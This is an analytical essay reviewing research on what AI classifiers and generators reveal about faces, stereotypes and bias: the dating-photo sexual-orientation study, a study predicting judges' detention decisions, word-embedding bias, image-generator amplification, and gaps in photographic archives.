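The scores for colour are above chance, but Wang's description of them as large effects is misleading. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, the scores for colour correspond to standardised differences of about 0.2 for men and 0.1 for women, which are small.

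Comparing faces with backgrounds gives better evidence. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, gay men's faces were 0.017 brighter than straight men's on average, and their backgrounds were 0.018 brighter. Testosterone can't darken a background, so lighting, editing or choice of location more likely explains most of the difference. Lesbians' pictures were darker than straight women's in both the face and the background.

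None of this rules out a contribution from face shape. Wang says dating photographs aren't suitable for answering that question and recommends pictures taken under controlled conditions.

### Signals and base rates

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that the study took these cues out of the social setting that gives them meaning. People on a dating site want suitable partners to notice them, so they may deliberately signal their orientation through clothes, grooming or expression. An algorithm that detects those signals has learned part of a social code, and Gelman and colleagues argue that the data provide no evidence about the origins of sexual orientation.

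They also warn that accuracy in a sample where half the people are gay is a poor guide to accuracy in the general population. Suppose 4% of people are gay and a classifier correctly labels 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. In a group of 1,000, it would label 36 gay people and 96 straight people as gay, so only 27% of the people it labelled gay would be gay.

Kosinski and Wang reply that someone misusing the software could target only the people with the highest scores. In their example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, nine of the ten with the highest scores were gay. Both calculations can be right because they use different cut-offs. The calculations matter for privacy, but they don't help determine whether the cues come from faces or habits.

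### Kosinski and Wang's reply

Kosinski and Wang say their study was never about the origins of sexual orientation. However, Gelman and colleagues quote the original article's stated aim to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation".

Their best evidence that face shape played a role is that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. An outline contains no eyeshadow or skin colour, but in an ordinary photograph it can still change with the camera's angle and distance.

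They also argue that the network should mostly ignore temporary features because it was trained to recognise the same person in different pictures. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests by the researcher Tom White, who used the same network's output to tell happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time. The output therefore still contains information about expression, which is temporary.

Kosinski and Wang point to heatmaps showing that their classifier relied on the face and ignored the background. This is compatible with the results of Dawei Wang, who retrained the model after covering the face. The background can contain information about sexual orientation even if the original classifier hardly used it.

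The original classifier also worked on Facebook photographs, but people choose those too. According to Gelman and colleagues, the gay men in that sample had liked pages such as "I love being gay", so they may have been unusually open about their orientation.

Kosinski and Wang argue that the threat to privacy remains even if every cue comes from grooming or lifestyle, because people make many of these choices unconsciously. This is a good argument about privacy, and it doesn't depend on the biological explanation.

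*Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, raises an unresolved question about the original data. It describes an anonymous reanalysis in which the AUC fell below 57% after the critics reshuffled the shared data and selected people again. Gelman had not checked the analysis. If the reshuffling separated people from their own face measurements, that mistake alone could have brought the AUC close to chance. Leuner and Dawei Wang both found above-chance accuracy in their own collections, so the reanalysis casts doubt on the original figures more than on the general result.

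### Tests that separate bodies from conventions

The same 71% accuracy could mean that lesbians and straight women have different faces, or that they follow different conventions when they choose a picture. Kosinski acknowledges in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* that accurate predictions don't necessarily mean liberals and conservatives have innately different faces. More pictures or a better model could raise the accuracy without showing which explanation is right, but several tests could help.

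| Test | Result if face shape matters most | Result if self-presentation matters most | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph everyone in the same way, without make-up or glasses and with hair covered | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls towards 50% | Disputed, and from human judges |
| Use pictures posted by friends | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls | Human judges fell from 58% to 52% for men |
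| Cover the face and train again | Accuracy falls towards 50% | Accuracy stays above 50% | 60% for men and 62% for women |
| Change one person's make-up or glasses | Prediction stays the same | Prediction may change | Predictions mostly stayed the same |
| Test the model in other countries or decades | The same cues work | Different cues work | No direct test in this dispute |

Standardised photographs would be the most useful because they remove many habits at once. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that human judges do no better than chance on such pictures. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences* disputes the idea that picture quality explains people's success, and counts roughly 22 articles in which people guessed better than chance from faces or parts of faces. An algorithm might also detect differences that people miss, so researchers need to test one on standardised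 pictures.

If the cues are conventions, the accuracy measures how closely people follow them. The eyeshadow rule's 63% accuracy shows a real pattern with many exceptions, but it doesn't show whether viewers hold a stereotype about lesbians and eyeshadow.

### Predicting a judge's decision from a face

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by predicting what a viewer does instead of what the person pictured is like. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studies judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, judges should base this decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

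The study used 51,751 cases from 2017 to 2020 and trained a network to predict from the booking photograph alone whether the judge would detain the defendant. Its AUC was only 62.5%, but the face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the study's full model could predict. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants whose faces had the highest predicted risk of detention than for the quarter with the lowest. The difference in detention rate between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

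Age, gender, race, skin colour and ratings of traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. People who tried to guess the judges' decisions from the photographs did only modestly better than chance, and their guesses didn't account for the network's success.

### Using generated faces to name a feature

A network's millions of internal numbers have no labels to show which cues it used. Comparing real photographs of people with high and low scores doesn't help much either, because any two faces differ in many ways unrelated to the score. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used an image generator to make pairs of artificial faces. They started with one face and gradually changed it to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention, while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

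In Bocconi University's *When well groomed face keeps you out jail*, people recruited online looked at pairs of faces and guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of detention. They learned after each guess whether they were right, and their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. When they then described the difference in their own words, over 30% named something like "well groomed".

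Using outsiders mattered because researchers who stare at pairs of faces long enough can find almost any pattern they expect. A separate group then rated the real booking photographs for grooming, without relying on the generated pairs, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then made new pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. People described one face in these pairs as wider, rounder or heavier. Judges detained the most well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the least well-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced.

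The researchers had also set aside 19,009 cases and left them untouched until a journal accepted the article. The main results were similar in those cases.

The method can only find features that people can recognise and describe. It still found two that staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't identified, despite working with defendants.

### Whether appearance causes detention

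The generated pairs show what changes the network's prediction, but the same features may not affect a judge's decision. Judges also have information from police officers, lawyers and sometimes relatives, which the network didn't have. A defendant who looks unkempt might also have no stable address, and a judge could reasonably treat the lack of an address as a sign of higher flight risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the two features didn't seem to be just stand-ins for drug use, mental health or social class, but they don't claim to have shown that either feature causes detention.

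Their strongest evidence about cause comes from an experiment in which ordinary people acted as judges. Participants saw a criminal record beside a face that the researchers had randomly altered to change how well groomed or how heavy it looked. They were more likely to detain people whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. Because the alterations were random, the pictures must have influenced the decisions.

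The participants weren't judges, however, and their decisions didn't send anyone to jail. Making a face look better groomed might also make it look younger or friendlier, so the name people gave the feature may not fully describe what influenced them.

A field experiment could test grooming more directly by offering a random half of defendants a shave, a comb and clean clothes before their hearings. Researchers couldn't change how heavy a defendant's face is, so they would probably have to use altered pictures to test that.

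## The argument that a biased system makes a stereotype visible

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on judges' decisions and used it to find patterns that people who work with defendants had missed. Some researchers argue more broadly that when an AI system picks up a stereotype from its data, people can see the stereotype more easily, so a biased output is useful evidence even if it also does harm.

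The argument has four steps.

1. People produce a collection of text or pictures, and their habits and beliefs leave regularities in it.
2. A model trained on the collection learns those regularities, including some that nobody meant to teach it.
3. The model's output shows them in a form that people can inspect, such as a picture, a ranking or a score.
4. A biased output is therefore evidence about the collection, and perhaps about the society that produced it.

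The approach is appealing partly because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and count the answers, which they can't do with a photographer or a newspaper editor.

### Word embeddings as records of stereotypes

Researchers first developed the idea using text. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used word embeddings learned from web text. Words that occur in similar contexts lie close together in these embeddings. They adapted the implicit association test by measuring distances between embeddings instead of people's reaction times.

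One of the three describes the results in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*. The three reproduced every human bias they tested. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and European American names were closer than African American names. They could also predict the percentage of women in 50 occupations from how close each occupation's name was to words for women.

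The post distinguishes prejudices from facts about the world, such as who does which job, and from harmless associations, like the one about flowers. An algorithm can't reliably tell these apart, so a person has to decide which of the three an output shows.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, tried to separate facts from stereotypes. They compared the gender associations of occupations in Google News text with women's share of each job and with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female it was. Separately, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in these associations and the employment figures for 41%. When the researchers used both together, the ratings still helped to predict the associations, but the employment figures no longer clearly did.

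This is some of the best evidence for the argument, because it suggests that a model can record what people believe as well as what is true. But the comparison may favour the ratings, because the crowd workers rated the same words that appear in the text, while a census category may cover several jobs or define one differently. When a calculation like this includes two related measures, the less exact one tends to show the weaker relationship.

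Garg and colleagues also used embeddings from each decade of the twentieth century. In the 1910s, the adjectives most closely associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "dreamy". By the 1990s they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". The biggest change came in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement.

Many tests of this kind start from a bias that psychologists already know about, so a match shows that the method works without revealing anything new. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a more surprising result. Kurdi and colleagues measured how strongly online text associated 20 social groups, such as professionals and unemployed people, with warmth and with competence. A leading theory of stereotypes predicted that the two would be unrelated, or that warmer groups would seem less competent. Instead, groups that scored higher on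 warmth also tended to score higher on competence, and implicit tests on people gave the same result.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) warns that many such studies use short word lists and no neutral words for comparison. Embeddings also can't show why two words occur together. As a reader commented under the Princeton post, an article complaining about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association.

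### The mirror and the diagnosis

Alice Xiang, who leads work on AI ethics at Sony, gave the argument its best-known image, AI as a mirror, in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2024). Xiang thinks asking whether people or machines are more biased is a distraction. AI reflects patterns in society and the views of its makers, so Xiang would rather ask what people can learn from the reflection.

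Xiang doesn't think the mirror is perfect. A dataset that represented the whole world would reduce the distortion, but an accurate reflection would still show society's injustices. Whether developers should correct for those injustices depends on the use. Predicting who will be arrested again requires accurate data on arrests, including the effects of biased policing, whereas deciding who should get bail involves a judgement about what is fair. The same distinction applies to pictures. A researcher measuring how newspapers portray nurses needs an accurate record, while a company whose software generates pictures of nurses is choosing what to show people.

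*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways computing can draw attention to a social problem. The first is as a "diagnostic" that measures the problem precisely. The paper cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that advertisements about arrest records appeared more often in searches for first names common among African Americans. This was probably because users clicked on those advertisements more often. Each user saw only their own clicks, so the pattern was invisible until Sweeney compared many searches.

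In the second role, an algorithm is a "synecdoche", a part that stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty, but Abebe and colleagues think it attracted more attention because it describes the algorithms that American authorities use to run services for poor people. Readers may then blame the algorithm and forget the poverty. When prisoners in Finland labelled text to train a classifier, the technology press treated this as a story about AI, although prisons have long used cheap labour.

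A diagnosis has to be accurate, whereas a synecdoche can succeed just by getting people to look.

### ImageNet Roulette

In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put ImageNet Roulette online. Visitors uploaded a photograph of themselves, and a model trained on ImageNet's categories for people gave them a label. Some labels were harmless occupations, while others were insults or racial slurs. The categories came from WordNet and had been publicly available in the dataset for about ten years, but few people outside the field had a reason to read them.

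Within days, ImageNet's creators announced that they would remove the person categories they judged offensive or sensitive, along with the pictures in them. They had already been reviewing the categories for about a year, so the artwork probably didn't prompt the review, though it may have hastened the announcement. In 2021 they also chose to obscure the faces in ImageNet's pictures. Xiang notes that faces remain unobscured in COCO, which also contains photographs of people from Flickr.

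ImageNet Roulette was a weak diagnostic. Nothing in a face shows that someone is a debtor or a criminal, but the model had to choose from the categories it was trained on. One visitor's label also couldn't show whether the model treated some groups worse than others, which would have required counting labels across many faces. It worked much better as a way to let one label represent the whole list of categories, because a visitor labeled with a slur could see without statistics that the list contained slurs.

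### Whether models copy their data or exaggerate it

Stereotypes that appear only as differences in proportion are harder to display. The second step of the argument requires a model to learn these proportions roughly as they are, but early evidence suggested that models show stronger associations than the data they draw on, an effect called amplification.

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a program to identify the activity in a picture and who was doing it. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but only 16% in the program's labels for new pictures. For serving, men's share fell from 40% to 12%. The skew grew by an average of five percentage points across activities.

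A program can exaggerate in this way if, like some gender classifiers, it relies on the setting when a face is hidden. Suppose it labels half the cooks correctly and labels everyone in the other half "woman". Men's share of the cooks would then fall from 33% to about 16%. Zhao and colleagues required the program's totals to stay close to those in the training data, which reduced the average amplification for activities by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

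Image generators seemed to amplify stereotypes too. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for 62 occupations with the pictures it had learned from. They measured amplification as

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Here *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the training pictures. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model generated, so *A* is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

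However, the researchers found that people write captions differently from prompts. Caption writers often mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If 30 of 100 mechanics were women, removing every caption that mentions gender would leave about 10 women and 49 men, so women's share would fall from 30% to about 16%. A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't mention gender, so it resembles the captions that remain.

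When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated pictures with training pictures that had more similar captions, most of the amplification disappeared.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 points |
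| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because many of those captions state the person's gender and the model only has to follow them. The figure was 2.05 points for captions that don't state gender.

These results support the second step, but they suggest that the output is evidence of how people write captions. The model seems to have learned fairly accurately who appears in images whose captions don't mention gender. Caption writers' habit of mentioning gender mainly when it is surprising is itself a sign of a stereotype, and no single caption could reveal that habit. A short prompt still produces a higher share of male engineers than the training data contains overall, so the explanation doesn't make the pictures more balanced.

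Small changes in wording can also reverse a result. The prompt "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model portrays attorneys.

An image generator's settings can also affect how biased its pictures are. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Its operator can change the number of steps and how closely the picture has to follow the prompt. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that changing such settings could increase or reduce bias without retraining. They also point out that some studies compare a model's pictures with employment figures and call the difference amplification, although this doesn't show whether the model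 exaggerated patterns in its training data or copied data that was already skewed.

### A comparison of 131 models

If models reflect their data, those trained on different collections should differ more than those built in different ways. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, using 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Their 26 association tests measured whether words or pictures for one group lay closer to pleasant things than those for another.

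The choice of training dataset predicted the strength of the associations better than anything else the researchers examined. The model's design, its size and the amount of training data made no clear difference. This fits the finding for LAION-400M that a straight line predicts 60–70% of the differences in gender bias between categories. But Ghate and colleagues didn't measure the associations in the datasets themselves, so their comparison shows that the data matter, but not that the models reproduce those associations accurately.

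About 79% of the results went in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people. Eight of the 26 tests compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. If every model gave the expected result on those eight, about 69% of the results for gender, race and age went in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore reflect human associations only loosely.

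Some results contradicted each other. When the researchers used only pictures, the models tended to associate older people with pleasant things, but with text they favoured younger people. An auditor could report opposite age stereotypes from the same models, depending on the test.

The datasets also reflect their developers' choices. Models had particularly strong associations when their developers used a neural network to select high-quality training data. The weakest associations came from a group that included models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose developers replaced people's names with the word "person". Ghate and colleagues suspect that replacing the names helped weaken the associations, but they haven't tested this.

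### When safety training hides an association

The third step assumes that people can see what a model has learned, but developers now train many models to refuse questions that invite stereotypes, such as whether the woman in a photograph is a chief executive or a secretary. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from four existing bias tests. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%.

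A model that refuses to answer questions about the person in a photograph may still have the association. To find out, the researchers attached a photograph of a face, wrote "I've attached my photo", and asked instead for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. No model refused. They then compared the characters' jobs and other traits across 500 photographs from each group.

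All 20 models gave different results for different groups. The characters in their stories were more often mechanics when the photograph showed a man and more often nurses when it showed a woman. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. The highest gender score among the models was 48. Even an unbiased model would usually score slightly above zero, because two sets of 500 stories would rarely contain the same number of nurses. Comparing two random sets of photographs from the same group would show how much of each score is due to chance.

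The models might also have chosen a female character for a woman and then given that character a stereotypical job. Hirota and colleagues consider it legitimate personalisation to match the character's gender to the user's, so they left gender out of the scores. The job would still reflect a stereotype, but one about the character rather than directly about the user.

Some of the differences would be almost impossible for a user to notice. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations of physics terms tended to be more technical when the photograph showed a white person. A user who gets a simpler explanation has no reason to suspect that someone else would get a more technical one.

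Scores for the three tasks in the study were only weakly related, so a model with little bias on one task could have much more on another. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are no longer current, and newer models need their own tests. In the mirror argument, then, a biased answer is evidence of an association, but a refusal or a balanced answer is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

In *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, Silk (2024) worries that correcting a model's output can hide problems in society too. Women run only about 10% of the largest American companies, and Silk argues that people who see many female chief executives in generated pictures may not realise how rare they are. Silk also discusses Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of multi-ethnic Nazi soldiers when users asked for German soldiers of 1943.

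The Gemini pictures were false about a particular time and place, which is a good reason to object to them. The argument about chief executives is weaker, because a page of pictures is a poor way to teach a percentage, and users can look up how many chief executives are women. Princeton CITP's post suggests leaving a model's learned associations alone and changing how the system acts on them. Researchers could then keep measuring the associations while users see fewer stereotypes, but only if the developer gives researchers access to the model's internal numbers.

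### Objections to the mirror

A mirror shows whatever is in front of it now, whereas a model can learn only from what somebody recorded and kept. One of Xiang's examples works against the mirror metaphor. In 2012 an app called StreetBump used the sensors in people's phones to find potholes in Boston. It undercounted them in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people had smartphones. A model trained on that data would have learned the distribution of smartphones as well as potholes.

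*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* makes the same point about language. People write about heads more often than kidneys, but kidneys are no rarer. The record is still worth studying for its own sake, because people form impressions from the pictures and articles they see. If the material is dated, its age can even be useful, as in Garg and colleagues' comparison of decades. But this justifies only a claim about what people published, not the larger claim about society.

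The metaphor can also make developers seem less responsible than they are. Silk writes that when a model doesn't produce a female chief executive, this is "not the algorithm's fault" because it reflects what it sees. But when Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave the same 75 prompts to 13 commercial image generators, the share of pictures showing men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. With about 75 pictures from each model, each figure could be off by around 11 points, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The eight companies behind these models could all draw on the same society, so their data, settings or corrections must explain much of the variation.

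| Type of profession | Men in the US workforce | Men in the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Not strongly associated with either | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras, who works for the company that makes the testing software, concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The first row supports this, but in the last row the share of men is slightly higher in the pictures than in the workforce. The models seem to overrepresent men in all three types of profession, which is a different problem from exaggerating every stereotype.

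Xiang could reply that the mirror was always meant to reflect the makers' views as well as society's. That is fair, but it makes a single biased picture harder to interpret, because the viewer can't tell whose views it reflects. Researchers can separate the two by changing one thing at a time, as Roos and colleagues did with the settings.

Inferring a model's training data from its output is also hard. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) gives the example of a developer who wants the share of women in generated pictures of each profession to match official employment figures. Training on pictures with exactly those shares isn't enough, and no known training method reliably gives the desired result. If the output is unpredictable in this way, nobody can infer the share of women in the training data from it.

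### Whether showing a stereotype spreads it

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) raises the concern that generated depictions may create or sustain a lower social status for some groups. Xiang adds that generated pictures can end up in films, art and other media, where they could strengthen the stereotypes the model learned. This concern is realistic because, in the experiments on search results, seeing pages of mostly male politicians lowered people's estimates of women's share of parliament.

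*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues more hopefully that because anyone can type a prompt, a wider range of users can test a model's portrayals and object to them, and developers can respond. This is true of the most obvious stereotypes, but most users aren't testing the model. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer and gets a man in a hard hat sees nothing unusual, because a single picture can't show that the model usually depicts engineers as men. An auditor can find this pattern by generating 500 pictures and counting the women.

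The argument therefore supports auditing models and publishing the results, preferably before release. Because an audit can reveal the pattern without millions of users seeing the pictures, the argument is a poor reason to leave a product uncorrected.

Publishing a measurement doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. Abebe and colleagues point out that Americans know the extent of homelessness and mass imprisonment but haven't agreed to do enough about either. Developers could also treat a published measure as a target, adjusting a model until it passes a well-known test of 75 professions without changing its other associations. Contreras withheld the full set of prompts partly to prevent this.

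### When the argument holds

How much a biased output can show depends on what other evidence accompanies it.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed besides the biased output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned an association | The same pattern across many prompts and settings | Hirota and colleagues' stories for different users |
| It learned the association from a particular collection | A count in that collection, and ideally a model retrained on altered data | Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of captions, without the retraining |
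| People hold the stereotype | A separate measure of what people believe | The crowd workers' ratings in Garg and colleagues' study |
| The stereotype differs from the facts | Reliable figures for the same people or jobs | Contreras's employment figures |

A model could learn an association from a collection that few people have seen, so each conclusion needs its own evidence. The dispute over dating-site photographs showed that even a very accurate model may not reveal which cues it used or where they came from.

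Outside researchers often lack the access they need to audit a system. Hirota and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of training data because developers disclose too little about it, and Abebe and colleagues note that a website's terms of service can expose auditors to legal trouble. Collecting pictures for an audit carries risks too. In 2018 IBM released a varied set of face photographs from Flickr so that researchers could check models for bias. According to Xiang, people sued the company under an Illinois privacy law for using their faces without proper consent, and IBM withdrew the dataset.

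## What a measured gap does and does not show about inequality

Suppose 20% of the engineers pictured in an archive are women. If women made up 10% of the engineering workforce at the time, the archive overrepresents them by 10 percentage points. Compared with an equal split, it underrepresents them by 30 points. Both statements are correct, and counting more pictures won't help a researcher choose between them.

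### Choosing a baseline

A researcher who wants to know whether photographers portrayed the profession accurately should use the workforce figure. But this baseline reflects employers' hiring decisions, whether or not they were fair. An archive with 10% women would match the workforce exactly, but if employers turned away qualified women, its accurate pictures would record the result of unjust hiring.

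Suppose that 30% of the qualified applicants were women. The share of women is then 10 percentage points lower in the archive (20%) and 20 points lower in the workforce (10%). Only the second gap bears on hiring, and measuring it doesn't require any photographs.

Using an equal split as the baseline also involves a value judgement. People who believe that women and men would become engineers equally often given the same opportunities may see 50% as the fair share. Others may think that pictures should show girls as many women as men in the job, whatever the workforce looks like. Xiang describes a related disagreement about whether American discrimination law should only stop people from treating individuals differently because of characteristics such as race, or should also help to dismantle the results of past discrimination. Someone who holds the second view has more reason to reject a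 baseline that past discrimination helped to produce.

The baseline should also cover the same years as the pictures. A workforce that averaged 10% women over 50 years might have started at 2% and ended at 18%. If nearly all the surviving photographs come from the final years, a collection in which 20% of the workers pictured are women is close to accurate.

There may be no official figure for race. Xiang notes that countries divide people into ethnic groups in very different ways, and that some refuse to collect data on race.

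### Unequal pictures and unequal treatment

A representation gap measures who appears in pictures, not who gets hired, promoted or paid fairly. If women made up half the people in a company's recruitment brochure, the brochure would have no gap compared with an equal split, even if the company employed very few women and paid them less than men. In Google's pictures, the age gap between women and men was only very weakly linked to the pay gap.

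To connect pictures with other kinds of inequality, researchers need other records.

| Claim about the engineers | Further data needed |
|---|---|
| Employers rejected qualified women | Applications, qualifications and hiring decisions |
| The company paid women less for the same work | Pay records for people with similar jobs and experience |
| Photographers overlooked the women | Lists of who was at work when the photographer visited |
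| The pictures discouraged women from applying | An experiment that randomly varies the pictures in job advertisements and counts the applications |

Even if companies that picture fewer women also pay women less, one may not cause the other. Brochures often show senior staff, so a shortage of senior women could produce both patterns. Comparing people at the same level would test this.

Labels can also miss unequal treatment happening in the picture itself. *Present or Absent?* (Stuber, 2025) describes a photograph from the early 1900s of people at an immigration station in New York. Commercial labelling services returned words such as "group", "child", "clothing" and "snapshot", but according to the caption, the people are waiting to be deported.

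### Captions for photographs of "human zoos"

From the 1870s, organisers in Europe and the United States put colonised people on display in zoos, parks and fairs, often after kidnapping or coercing them. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) used photographs of these "human zoos" to test whether AI would repeat the organisers' view of the people on display. In July 2024 they gave 100 photographs to Midjourney, an image-generation service that could also describe pictures, and collected 20 captions for each.

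They sorted the harmful language into five types, and a caption could contain several.

| Type of harm | Example | Share of the 2,000 captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Calling traditional clothing rags | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | Reducing a culture to "tribal" or "traditional" | 41.6% |
| Othering | Calling people exotic or primitive | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Describing adults as children | 26.8% |
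| Dehumanisation | Describing people as animals or objects | 11.1% |

Some captions also described coercion as pleasant. In a photograph from the 1958 world's fair in Brussels, white Belgians feed a Congolese girl through a fence, and one caption presented this as a scene of inclusivity. Another described women and children on display in Paris in 1895 as looking happy. Software that counts smiles could make the same mistake even if it detected every smile correctly, because a smile doesn't show whether someone was free to leave.

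The percentages are less informative than the examples. Alenichev and colleagues had no comparison group, such as photographs of Europeans at fairs in the same years. Midjourney may misdescribe clothing and activities in many old photographs, so the 54.5% doesn't measure how much worse it did for colonised people. The categories are also broad. The researchers counted "African" as essentialism in some captions, although 60 of the 100 photographs showed people from Africa. They acknowledge that such coding is subjective. But captions that called people apes are harmful even without a comparison group.

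The sample doesn't represent all such photographs either. The researchers chose ones that were common online because Midjourney's developers had probably used them in training. They tried 134, but Midjourney's filters rejected 34.

### How people disappear before anyone counts

Many people never make it into the collection that a researcher counts. A hypothetical history of the engineers' archive shows how women's share can change as people are left out.

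| Stage | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked as engineers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Appeared in a photograph | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Appeared in one that survived | 30 | 135 | 18% |
| Had a catalogue entry as an engineer | 20 | 120 | 14% |
| Appeared in the online collection | 20 | 80 | 20% |

In this history, the company's photographer liked to photograph its few women engineers. A cataloguer later assumed that ten of them were secretaries and left 15 men without a job title. The archive then put its women's history photographs online first. A researcher who downloads the collection gets only the last row, and could easily conclude that the company hired more women than it did.

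If the archive kept good records, the researcher can undo some of these steps. For example, if the records show that all the catalogued women but only two thirds of the catalogued men are online, the researcher can divide the 80 men online by two thirds to recover the original 120. This method can't recover a group that is missing altogether. If the photographer never photographed the company's Black engineers, their count is zero, and multiplying it by any correction still gives zero. Only another source, such as a staff list, would show that they existed.

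Archives rarely have time to describe every photograph. Stuber explains that they often acquire large, mixed collections faster than staff can process them, and that their guides usually describe boxes and folders instead of single pictures. Stuber quotes the information specialist Murtha Baca as saying that "digitization does not equal access." A scanned picture is still hard to find if it has no description.

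### Missing photographs of colonial violence

Archivists sometimes have good reasons to leave pictures offline. In *Sensitivity and Access*, Dentler, Jaillant and colleagues (2024) describe EyCon, a project that gathered photographs of colonial conflicts between 1880 and 1918 from French and British archives. One French archive has put more than 600,000 images from colonial Algeria online. But many of the most sensitive colonial photographs, particularly those of violence, are still undigitised or hard to find. Dentler and colleagues warn that this could make the online record look "sanitized".

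The choice of which photographs to put online could have a large effect on a count. Suppose that 300 of an archive's 1,000 photographs show violence, and that staff put 90 of those online along with 630 of the other 700. Violence would then appear in 30% of the archive but 12.5% of the online photographs, and software that labelled every online photograph correctly would still report 12.5%.

Publishing every picture in an archive could hurt the people pictured or their descendants. Dentler and colleagues discuss a photograph of a crying child on the Caribbean island of St Croix, taken around 1910, which passed from Danish colonists' albums into the Royal Danish Library's online collection. The researcher Temi Odumosu used it to argue that archives should handle such pictures with care and add context. An archive that withholds pictures could still publish how many there are and what they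 show, which would let researchers correct their totals.

Another problem is that colonial institutions wrote most of the descriptions of colonial photographs. The EyCon team therefore built an experimental search tool that combines captions with visual similarity. They trained the visual part on pictures they had degraded to look old. They haven't tested the tool at scale, so it isn't clear how much it would help. It also can't find photographs that nobody has scanned.

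### Counting people without sorting them

Stuber and colleagues at the Getty Research Institute's Photography Unbound project ran a standard detection program on about 30,000 digitised photographs, mostly from the nineteenth century. They chose to detect only whether people were present, and did not label anyone's gender or race. Stuber argues that such labels continue physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging people's character from their faces and bodies.

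Even this simple measure can test a claim about portrayal. Alexander Supartono, a member of the team, suspected that European photographers in colonial Java tended to leave people out of pictures of religious sites because they saw the places as ancient ruins. He suspected that Kassian Cephas, an Indigenous photographer, was more likely to include people because the sites were still in religious use. Researchers could check this by counting pictures with and without people, but Stuber doesn't give the totals, so it remains a hypothesis.

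The software can also draw attention to people the catalogue doesn't mention. A photograph taken in Buenos Aires around 1866 is titled only "Rancho", but the program detected a child and two women sitting outside the building. In a picture of a railway station from the same album, it detected one person and missed several others, including labourers. Stuber argues that the mistake is still useful because a reviewer who checks the result will look for the others. That holds for someone studying a single photograph, but a researcher who relies on automatic counts across all 30,000 photographs will leave those labourers out again.

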